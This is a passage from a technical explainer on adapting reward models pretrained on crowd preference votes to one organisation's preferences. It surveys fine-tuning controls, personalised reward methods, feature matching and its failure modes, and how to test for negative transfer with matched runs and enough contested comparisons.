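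Updating all the weights removes this limit, but it also lets the model memorise the 2,000 comparisons more easily, including the mistakes. Some of the crowd's preferences will still remain because none of the comparisons bears on them. A cautious developer would start with the scoring layer, then try an adapter, and update all the weights only if that improves accuracy on contested comparisons kept out of training.

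### Learning rate and stopping point

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model at a learning rate of one millionth, with 64 comparisons per step and a single pass through about 49,000 comparisons. That takes about 770 steps, while one pass through the charity's 2,000 comparisons takes 31. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, each step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. With the same settings, the charity's model could move only about a twenty-fifth as far and would keep most of the crowd's preferences, so the charity needs a higher rate or several passes.

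The one-trait calculation shows what stopping early does. Let $\theta_S$ be the score gap that the crowd's votes give to a trait and $\theta_T$ the gap that best fits the charity's comparisons. Suppose the drafts differ in that trait in a share $q$ of the comparisons, and that traits vary independently. Near even odds, after $t$ steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the gap is about

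$$\theta_t \approx \theta_T + e^{-\eta q t/4}\,(\theta_S - \theta_T).$$

The exponential factor is the weight the crowd still has. It shrinks faster for common traits than for rare ones. If all 2,000 pairs differ in length, the developer might train until the crowd's weight on length has fallen to 5%. On a trait that appears in only 50 of the pairs, such as the wording of doubts about drug interactions, the crowd's weight would still be 93%.

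This is partly what the charity wants, since the crowd is most useful where the charity has few comparisons. But the stopping point doesn't depend on whether the crowd is right about drug interactions. If the audit found disagreement there, the charity should collect more comparisons on that topic or repeat the ones it has.

To choose when to stop, the developer can hold back a few hundred of the charity's comparisons and train until the loss on them stops falling. It should track the loss on the contested ones separately, because they are a minority and the overall loss can level off while the model is still improving on them.

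### Penalties for moving away from the pretrained model

A developer can also limit the movement directly, by adding a penalty to the loss on the principal's comparisons:

$$L_T(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the set of weights after preference pretraining on the crowd's comparisons, and a larger $\rho$ keeps the fine-tuned weights closer to $\theta_0$. The penalty has the same form as the ridge correction in Trans-BT, but its effect is harder to predict because a tiny change to some of a network's weights can reverse a ranking, while a large change to others has no effect. The penalty also discourages a deliberate correction about length as much as an accidental loss of medical knowledge.

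A more selective penalty would apply to predictions instead of weights. The developer could penalise the model for changing its predictions on forum comparisons where the charity agreed with the voters. This would partly protect the judgements that the charity and the voters share, while leaving the preference for length free to change.

In a third approach, Cheng and colleagues kept training the model during fine-tuning to predict the text of the preferred answers, as Anthropic had done in pretraining. With a weight of 0.1 on this second loss, the model kept much more of its accuracy on general preferences and learned the new ones almost as well. With a weight of 1, it kept its general accuracy but learned the new preferences noticeably less well.

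### An early test with four simulated domains

These results come from one of the first experiments on general-then-custom training. Cheng and colleagues simulated four principals by asking ChatGPT to answer each of 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. They also kept an ordinary answer to each question. In the academic data, the researcher's answer is marked as better than the other four; in the business data, the manager's is, and so on. That makes four comparisons per question, or 52,000 per domain, and they used 5% of these as the test set.

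The researchers started from the language model LLaMA, trained it on fewer than 200,000 general comparisons, and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each domain. The general data included about 91,000 Anthropic comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger version of this data added comparisons of answers to factual questions and comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. The table shows accuracy on each domain's test set.

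| General stage | Academic | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 72.3 | 85.3 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 80.9 | 78.2 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| The same, with text prediction in fine-tuning | 81.3 | 78.1 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| All general data | 81.4 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 |

The general stage raised average accuracy by about five points, even though each domain had about 25 times as many comparisons as the charity. Accuracy on general preferences then fell during fine-tuning in all four domains. Using all the general data made this drop smaller but lowered accuracy on custom preferences by about one point.

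Some of the fall in general accuracy is desirable when the principal disagrees with the crowd, but Cheng and colleagues treat it as damage to be limited. A model that has learned the charity's taste for short answers should choose the crowd's preferred answer less often. The experiment doesn't separate these desirable losses from harmful ones, such as when the model misses factual errors it used to catch. It also tests whether the model recognises a persona's style more than it tests judgement, because the winning answer in each domain is always the one written in the voice of that domain's persona.

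One model can't serve all four domains because their labels conflict. When the researcher's answer is compared with the manager's, the academic and business data give opposite labels, so a model that isn't told the domain must be wrong for one of them. Twelve of every 16 comparisons conflict in this way. Even if the model got the other four right, its average accuracy couldn't exceed 62.5%, compared with 83.1% for the separate copies.

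### How far a general model gets

Real principals disagree in less orderly ways. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested general reward models on 2,830 questions from individual users. For each question, an existing dataset lists what the user wanted from an answer. Google's model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that meets these criteria and another that deliberately avoids them. The reward models had to pick the answer that meets the criteria without any information about the user.

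The best of them was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which scored 72% to 76% depending on the topic, and 98% to 99% when it also received the user's history and criteria. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 67% to 72%. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better, but no model can infer an unusual wish from the question alone.

Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. General quality probably contributes too. Human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of five for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could get some comparisons right without any information about personal taste. The near-perfect score is also inflated, because the same model had written the preferred answers from the same criteria.

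The criteria helped because they were explicit. When the researchers gave the reward models a user's raw history of past questions instead, accuracy usually fell. They then trained a separate model to infer a list of likely criteria from the history. Using this list restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original scores. An organisation with a written policy can skip this inference and give its criteria directly to a reward model that accepts instructions.

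Accuracy on this benchmark is only a rough guide to how useful a reward model is. Ma and colleagues used six of the models to choose the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a chat model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and performance was 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training. One small model averaged only 54% on the benchmark but came second of the six in both uses.

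### Learning a starting point that adapts quickly

A principal with 2,000 comparisons can have its own copy of a reward model. For one with only a handful, a developer can share most of the model among many principals and fit a small part to each. *One Adapts to Any* describes such a method, Meta Reward Modeling. Each user's score is a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

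The functions $\phi_k$ take fixed features from Skywork-Reward as input. The researchers used only two functions, so each new user needs just two weights.

Training splits each existing user's comparisons into a small part for adapting (10%) and a large part for checking (90%). It then alternates between two updates. The first starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes one step on the user's small part:

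$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{adapt}}(w_0).$$

The second changes $w_0$ and the functions $\phi_k$ to reduce the loss of the adapted weights $w_i$ on the large part. By the chain rule, user $i$'s contribution to the gradient for $w_0$ is

$$\big(I - \alpha\,\nabla^2 L_i^{\text{adapt}}(w_0)\big)\,\nabla L_i^{\text{check}}(w_i).$$

The result is a starting point from which one step works well, which may differ from the best model to use without adapting.

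If half the users like long answers and half like short ones, pooled training doesn't favor keeping a function that measures length, but Meta Reward Modeling does, because a few comparisons from a new user can then raise or lower the weight on length. However, Meta Reward Modeling requires a record of which user made each comparison, and a forum's vote totals don't include that.

The method also gives more weight to users whose loss stays high after the model adapts to them, so that the majority doesn't dominate. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 64.5% to 64.9% for new users and from 37.2% to 37.9% for the tenth with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy is below 50% partly by chance, because each user had only a few test comparisons and the researchers selected the lowest scores.

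A starting point that adapts well mattered more. When the researchers fitted each user's weights without it, accuracy for new users fell to 63.1%. Replacing the two weights with a small network that adapted as a whole gave 63.8%. With so few comparisons per person, both designs did worse than a single model for everyone, which reached 64.2%.

### Updating weights without gradient descent

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that small reward models are bad at inferring preferences from comparisons in the prompt, which might otherwise be a simpler alternative to fine-tuning on the principal's comparisons. When the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt were swapped so that the examples described a user with the opposite preference, the models changed only 14% of their previously correct predictions, although they had trained on prompts of this kind.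 Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the labels gave no consistent improvement.

The researchers' alternative, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), stores the comparisons in some of the model's weights. Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$. Starting from the shared weights $W_0$ of certain layers, the method calculates

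$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)^{\top},$$

where $v$ is a direction linked to higher scores. In a simplified version with one layer, the score of a new response with representation $k$ changes by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k.$$

Fine-tuning therefore raises a response's score if it resembles what the user chose and lowers the score if it resembles what the user rejected. Swapping the labels exactly reverses this change. In the full model, swapping them changed 78% of the correct predictions.

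Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this update gives no extra weight to comparisons that contradict the current scores, which is a drawback for contested comparisons. The corrections also add up without limit, so with 2,000 comparisons instead of the four per user in the experiments, the total could be hundreds of times as large unless the developer reduced $\eta$.

Wang and colleagues found that P-TTT was 6 to 10 times faster than fine-tuning the model for each user, but they compared the two only on speed. The speedup matters little to a charity that fine-tunes once.

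### Inferring a persona and borrowing from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model reads three of a user's earlier comparisons, describes the user's likely preferences, turns that description into weighted criteria, and scores both responses against them. The researchers first trained it on examples written by OpenAI's o3 and filtered for quality. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices and criteria that matched the user's stated preferences, and finally gave it more of the difficult cases.

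On data from Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one comparison per user to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth comparison did not improve it (72.5%).

The model can also use similar people's preferences. The researchers grouped the inferred descriptions into 50 clusters and, for each new comparison, found the most similar users in the same cluster. The final score adds two averages, one over $m$ separate attempts at the user's own criteria and one over $n$ similar users:

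$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}.$$

With 16 attempts and eight similar users, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose to 75.9%. Most of this gain came from the extra computation, since making 32 attempts at the user's own criteria, without similar users, gave 75.6%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Adding 16 similar users instead of eight to the user's own criteria reduced accuracy to 72.6%, and using eight similar users without those criteria gave only 66.9%. Other people's preferences helped when added to the user's own criteria but were a poor replacement for them, even when the model had selected the people for their similarity.

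A preliminary test with o3 may be more useful for an organisation. On a sample from PRISM, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices without any information about the user and 64.2% with the user's own written requirements for the answers, which still left more than a third of choices unpredicted. Adding an inferred persona and the user's ratings of different qualities raised accuracy to 66.2%.

### What the personal part adds

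The table compares each of the three methods with a single Bradley–Terry model for all users. It shows P-GenRM without extra attempts or similar users, and P-TTT on a half-billion-parameter model. The Meta Reward Modeling figures are for new users and use the first version of Skywork-Reward.

| Method | Test data | Examples per user | One model for all | With personal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
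| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit summaries | 50 comparisons | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| P-GenRM (8 billion) | Chatbot Arena | 3 comparisons | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| P-GenRM (8 billion) | PRISM | 3 comparisons | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| P-TTT | Two simulated user types | 4 comparisons | 49.9 | 75.4 |
| P-TTT | Four simulated user types | 4 comparisons | 58.4 | 64.0 |
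| P-TTT | PersonalLLM, simulated users | 4 comparisons | 48.8 | 61.3 |

The gains on real people's choices range from less than one point to about five. Part of P-GenRM's advantage comes from reasoning before scoring, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't do. With 70 billion parameters, P-GenRM's lead on Chatbot Arena shrank to 2.3 points.

The much larger gains come from simulated users, whose preferences are consistent and often opposed. In the test with two types of user, one prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Both types appeared in training, so the model only had to identify the user's type from four comparisons. Learning the preferences of a principal whose values did not appear in training is harder. Meta Reward Modeling also did well in the two-type test, with 69.6%, which suggests that its small gains on PRISM are partly due to the data. Real users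 may be less consistent, or may mostly agree with one another.

These methods are mainly a fallback for the charity, because its 2,000 comparisons are enough for ordinary fine-tuning. A single clinic with 20 comparisons could use a shared model that the developer had trained on data from many other organisations.

### Making the crowd's features match the principal's

All these methods use labels from the principal. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduced DIAL, which needs only unlabelled prompts and responses from the principal. DIAL is meant to make the model's features the same for the crowd's data and the principal's, so that a scoring layer trained on the crowd's labels also works for the principal.

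The model has two outputs. One is the usual reward, which learns from the crowd's comparisons. The other is a critic, $d$, which tries to give the crowd's responses higher values than the principal's. The language model, with weights $\theta$, adjusts its features to defeat the critic, whose own weights are $\psi$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{S}[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)] - \lambda\,G(\psi).$$

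The penalty $G$ limits how steeply the critic's values can change. With that limit, the largest difference in average values approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other. Training ideally ends when the critic can no longer distinguish the two sets.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model on four kinds of transfer. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human marks.

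| Labelled data → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten safety comparisons → the full dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Short arguments → full student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. On essays, it did much worse than a model trained on target labels, and a simpler method that adds text prediction did as well as DIAL.

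The first two tests are almost pure covariate shift. The researchers translated or rewrote Reddit posts and kept the original votes, so the preferences stayed the same by construction. Their theorem makes the same assumption. If one true reward function applies to both sets, and the model's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs, then

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(S,T),$$

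where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and each $\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. Reducing the crowd error and the distance together then lowers the limit on the principal's error. The theorem has no term for disagreement between the crowd and the principal.

### Why matching features can make errors worse

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of what can go wrong. In a version adapted to the charity, each answer has a number that records both its source and its length. Forum answers run from −1 (the shortest) to 0 (the longest), and the charity's drafts run from 1 to 2. The forum approves of the longer half of its answers (above −0.5), and the charity approves of the shorter half of its drafts (below 1.5). A single rule that approves any answer between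 −0.5 and 1.5 gets every case right.

Now match the features by adding 1 to every forum answer and subtracting 1 from every draft. Both sets run from 0 to 1, and no critic can tell them apart. But at every length the forum and the charity now want opposite things, so every possible rule satisfies

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1.$$

A single model needs information about where an answer came from to apply two different preferences, and matching removed that information. Only the forum's labels are available, so training drives $\varepsilon_S$ towards 0 and $\varepsilon_T$ towards 1.

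Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound. Let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that runs from 0 to 1. If the labels $Y$ differ between the two sets at least as much as the features $Z$ do, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

Predictions depend only on the features, so they can't differ between the sets by more than the features do. If the right answers differ by more than that, some predictions must be wrong. Making the features more alike reduces $d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$ and so raises the minimum error.

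With comparisons, the bound depends on how the developer orders the two responses in each pair. If the order is random, the first response wins half the time in both sets, so the label distributions are identical and the bound is zero. If the longer response always comes first, the label distributions reflect the difference in taste. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the forum's comparisons and 20% of the charity's, and the features of the ordered pairs match perfectly between the two sets. By the bound, the two error rates then add up to at least 6%.

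A direct count gives a much higher minimum. With matching features, the model must choose the longer response equally often in both sets. If it does so 60% of the time, as the forum's voters do, it is wrong on at least 40% of the charity's comparisons. Any other rate moves some of the error to the forum's comparisons, and the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

Under pure covariate shift, matching can still help, as long as the features keep the information that determines the preference. Even then, the features can match in the wrong way. Wu and Choudhury describe an odd-one-out puzzle where the labelled examples have a vegetable among fruits and the unlabelled ones have a fruit among vegetables. A model could treat fruits and vegetables as equivalent when matching the sets and still learn "choose whatever isn't a fruit", which is right for the labelled examples but wrong for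 the unlabelled ones.

The charity could reasonably try DIAL on judgements it shares with the forum, such as whether an answer addresses the question, but it shouldn't expect the method to correct the preference for length. It should use some of its labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training, because accuracy on the crowd's data can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues used a similar feature-matching method to train digit classifiers, accuracy on the target images rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source images kept improving.

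## Testing whether preference pretraining helped

Suppose the charity's model, after preference pretraining and fine-tuning, picks the response the staff prefer in 81% of test comparisons. That figure doesn't show whether the forum votes helped, because a model trained only on the charity's comparisons might have reached 74% or 85%. The charity has to train that model too and compare their scores.

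### The definition of negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave this comparison a formal definition. Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data and $R_T$ the expected loss on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R_T(A(S,T)) > R_T(A(\varnothing,T)),$$

and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. The right-hand side is the target-only baseline. If the loss is the error rate and the baseline reaches 74%, the charity's gap is $0.19 - 0.26 = -0.07$, so the votes helped.

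Wang and colleagues compare the same algorithm with and without the source data, and they justify this by ruling out two alternatives. If a developer compared the best possible algorithm that has the source data with the best possible one that lacks it, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm can always ignore the source data. If the developer instead compared the algorithm in use with the best possible target-only algorithm, an algorithm that ignored the source data would count as a case of negative transfer whenever a better target-only algorithm existed. Also, nobody can measure how well the best possible algorithm performs.

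For a reward model, the algorithm includes the language model, the loss, the weights that fine-tuning can change, and how the developer picks the learning rate and stopping point. If the charity compared an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on votes with an older, smaller one it already had, it couldn't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of size.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that computing the gap also requires labelled target data, so a principal with no comparisons of its own can't run the test.

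### What makes source data harmful

Wang and colleagues identify three factors: the algorithm, the divergence between source and target, and the amount of labelled target data. They tested all three on image classifiers, so their numbers are about transfer in general, not preference pretraining.

One experiment used Amazon product photos as the source and digital SLR photos of the same 31 kinds of object as the target. The researchers damaged a share of the source photos by rotating them, flipping them or adding noise, and gave an equal share random labels. They then trained a feature-matching method, similar in aim to DIAL, with and without the source data. The table shows the difference in accuracy in percentage points. A positive number means that the source data lowered accuracy.

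| Target training photos with labels | No damage | 30% damaged | 70% damaged | 90% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

Without any target labels, the baseline could only guess, so even badly damaged source photos helped. Even undamaged Amazon photos did harm once half the target photos had labels. The model trained with source data still improved as the researchers added labels, but the baseline improved more. With 30% damage, the model's accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, while the baseline's rose from 4% to 90%.

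The researchers found no negative transfer when they damaged the photos but not the labels, using three methods on two very similar sets of photos. The source data still improved accuracy by 6 to 8 points when every source photo was damaged and 30% of the target was labelled. This fits the view that preference shift is more dangerous than covariate shift. But random labels are a poor imitation of a crowd, because a model can more easily learn a consistent taste, such as the forum's preference for long answers.

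The same data can help or harm depending on the algorithm. With 70% damage and at most three labelled target photos per category, the average gap over eight transfer tasks ranged from 4.4 points for one deep-learning method to −2.7 for another. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports a similar result for reward models. It used 45,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena visitors and 110,000 labelled by the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people on 68% of the pairs that both had judged. Adding Gemini's comparisons to the human ones gave no improvement when every comparison had the same weight, but the mixture gave the best results when the training procedure learned a weight for each comparison.

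Zhang and colleagues add that transfer depends on the quality of both the source and target data. Noisy source labels can cause negative transfer, as can a source model that has overfitted or underfitted. Errors by the charity's own staff would matter too.

### From 200 comparisons to 20,000

The same forum votes can help a principal with 200 comparisons and harm one with 20,000, because the baseline improves with every comparison while the crowd's bias may stay. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the crowd still has 10% of the weight on some trait, and its log-odds differ from the charity's by 0.2. By the one-trait calculation, the squared error with $n$ comparisons is

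$$0.1^2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.9^2 \times \frac{4}{n},$$

compared with $4/n$ for the baseline. At 200 comparisons, this is 0.0166 against 0.0200, so the votes help. At 20,000, it is 0.00056 against 0.00020, and the error is nearly three times as large as without them. If the crowd keeps a weight $w$ and differs by $\delta$, the two errors are equal at

$$n = \frac{4(2-w)}{w\,\delta^2},$$

which is 1,900 comparisons here.

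The crossover happens only because the crowd's weight stays at 10%. If the developer chose the best weight for each amount of data, that weight would shrink towards zero as the data grew, and the votes would never do harm in this calculation. In practice, whether the votes do harm depends on how quickly fine-tuning reduces the crowd's influence as the principal's data grows.

Other kinds of pretraining sometimes fail this test. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) found that, given plenty of target data, some small language models ended up worse with pretraining than without it. The researchers call this ossification, because the pretrained weights no longer adapt well. They add that better tuning might have fixed it and large models might behave differently. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports a large effect only in the extreme case where 90% of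 the pretraining tokens were repeats, which made the fine-tuned model perform like one 1.6 times smaller. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) found that, for models of molecules, pretraining went from helping to hurting at about 40,000 target examples on one dataset. None of these experiments involved preferences. WorldPM's gains also shrank with larger fine-tuning sets, though perhaps for other reasons.

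There is also a theoretical case in which the amount of target data makes no difference. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, studies linear regression with more coefficients than examples. Fine-tuning pays a penalty for moving away from the source solution $\hat w_S$, and the baseline pays the same penalty for moving away from zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, transfer helps exactly when

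$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat w_S - w_T\rVert^2 < \lVert w_T\rVert^2,$$

where $w_T$ holds the true target coefficients. In words, the source solution has to be a better starting guess than zero. The number of target examples doesn't appear, so a source that helps with 10 examples also helps with 10,000. In this setting the source only fills in what the target data leaves undecided, and its influence fades by itself. When inputs are correlated, as features of text are, the condition also involves the target inputs, and more data can change the answer.

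Theory therefore allows both outcomes, and a developer has to find out by training models on different amounts of the principal's data.

### Matched runs

The developer makes two versions of one language model, one with preference pretraining and one without. The developer then fine-tunes both in the same way, on the same comparisons from the charity in the same order.

The developer should put the same effort into tuning the pretrained model and the baseline, because otherwise the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. Their best settings may differ, since a model that has to unlearn a preference may need a higher learning rate or more passes over the data than one that starts fresh. If the developer tries eight learning rates for the pretrained model, it should try the same eight for the baseline and use the best one for each.

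A small selection set, separate from the training and test data, is enough for these choices. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used the same 100 examples, separate from the test set, to decide when to stop training for every method. It also used matching random seeds for the models it compared.

Seeds determine details such as the initial scoring layer and the order of the data, and can produce differences that look like real effects. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with three seeds each and found standard deviations in accuracy of up to 0.77 points. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.7 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so chance could easily produce a gap of almost 2 points. Averaging five runs of each version reduces that gap to about 0.9 points.

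To draw a learning curve, the developer repeats the test with, say, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,150 of the charity's comparisons, with each smaller set contained in the next. With five seeds and two versions, this takes 50 fine-tuning runs, not counting the tuning. These runs are short, and the compute-intensive pretraining happens only once. If the two curves are converging, the advantage may disappear by the time the charity has collected more data. Because the seeds vary only the fine-tuning, the result applies only to that particular pretrained model.

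The test labels should come from the charity's staff. An AI judge would be cheaper, but its choices may lean toward the crowd's. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three language models judge comparisons from MultiPref, which both crowdworkers and experts had labelled. All three agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts'. Labels from such a judge could make preference pretraining look better than it is. The judges also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the responses.

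### What overall accuracy can hide

Even a careful test can give the wrong answer if the charity looks only at overall accuracy. Suppose that 10% of its test comparisons are contested, and the matched runs give these results:

| Test comparisons | Share | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| Contested | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 74% | 81% |

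In a test of 1,000 comparisons, pretraining leads the model to get 90 more uncontested comparisons right and 20 more contested ones wrong, so overall accuracy rises by seven points. But on the contested comparisons, the model now agrees with the crowd more often than with the charity. The charity needs its own reward model for these comparisons, since it could have used the crowd's for the others. If accuracy on each type of comparison stayed the same, pretraining would lower overall accuracy only if more than a third of the comparisons were contested.

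A contested share of 10% is realistic. Jha found that the crowd and the experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Jha considers this a minimum because these are the easier cases. On the full dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how one breaks ties within a group. Yet the six chatbots in the data ranked in the same order by win rate whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowd's, which is possible because disagreements about single responses can cancel out in an average.

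*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers of hateful and offensive posts. Three classifiers had almost the same overall accuracy, from 68.8% to 69.1%. On posts that annotators disagreed about, one scored 54.5% and the other two about 58%. On the disputed posts in the "offensive" category, the lower-scoring classifier got 24.5% right, compared with 45.4% for one of the others.

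The charity should therefore report contested and uncontested comparisons separately at every point on the learning curve. It should also decide before the test how large a loss on contested comparisons it would accept for better judgement elsewhere, because it will be tempted to dismiss the loss after seeing a seven-point gain.

### How many contested comparisons the test needs

Both models judge the same pairs, so only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right can separate them. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses the counts of these pairs. Let $\psi$ be their share and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy. The formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives for the required number of pairs then becomes

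$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of pairs, and the charity wants to detect a five-point difference in accuracy. Then $N = 7.85 \times 0.1975 / 0.0025 \approx 620$. Allowing for the slightly larger variance when the models are equally good raises this to about 625 pairs. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 155 pairs, and detecting a two-point difference about 3,900.

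Using the same pairs for both models saves a lot of labelling. If each model had its own test set, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 pairs for each. Kotawala found a similar saving on a public leaderboard, where the paired design typically needed less than half as many questions. Three of the five sample-size tools and formulas Kotawala compared give the number for unpaired tests. Kotawala warns that multiplying this number by one minus the correlation between the models gives about half the correct answer.

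These numbers apply only to contested comparisons. If 10% of the charity's comparisons are contested, a random sample would need about 6,250 labels to contain 625 of them, which is three times the charity's budget. The charity would need fewer labels if it sampled pairs where disagreement is common. In the hypothetical audit, staff disagreed with 55% of the votes for a much longer response, so labelling 550 such pairs would yield about 300 contested ones. With 300, the test can detect a difference of about seven points.

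The charity could then split the 2,000 comparisons into 550 of these candidates, 200 drawn at random to estimate overall accuracy, 100 for selection and 1,150 for training. Once it has decided, it can train the final model on all 2,000.

A pair should count as contested when the crowd's majority disagrees with the charity's label, whatever either model predicts. If the charity instead collected pairs that the pretrained model had got wrong, that model would do badly on them because of how they were chosen. To find the crowd's majority on its own drafts, the charity would need to pay several crowdworkers to judge each pair.

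The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but five pairs of drafts about the same question are not. When Kotawala grouped one benchmark's questions by subject, the test couldn't reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, up from four. The charity should use one pair per question where it can, and keep all pairs about the same question in the same part of the data.

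### Gains on source data that did not carry over

Accuracy on held-out forum votes would be much easier to measure, since it needs no labels from the charity. In a May 2026 study, Le and colleagues tested how well such gains carry over from one set of preferences to another. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. The small model learned from the real labels on half of a dataset, then labelled the other half to train the larger model. They tested both models on the same dataset and, without further training, on two others.

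The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to train one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to train one with 8 billion. The table shows some of the gains that did not carry over, measured as the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller one's, in percentage points.

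| Larger model and training method | Source | Gain on source | Target | Gain on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | RAIL | 0.0 |
| Llama, rewarded for confidence | Anthropic Harmless | 3.3 | RAIL | −0.3 |
| Qwen, rewarded for confidence | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.2 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.4 |
| Qwen, kept close to the original model | HelpSteer3 | 0.3 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.6 |

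The losses of less than half a point are within the variation between seeds. With plain training, the larger model beat the smaller one in 22 of the 24 transfers, though an 8-billion-parameter model ought to beat a much smaller one.

A stricter comparison is with a large model trained on the target's real labels. On their own source datasets, the plainly trained models came within 1.0 point of such a model on average, but on other datasets they were 6.4 points behind. The weak labels don't explain most of that gap, because large models trained on the source's real labels were still 5.2 points behind on other datasets.

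Source accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. One training method lowered Llama's accuracy on the source, HelpSteer3, by 15.7 points but raised it on the target, Anthropic Helpful, by 10.0. A developer choosing by source accuracy would have rejected the model that did better on the target.

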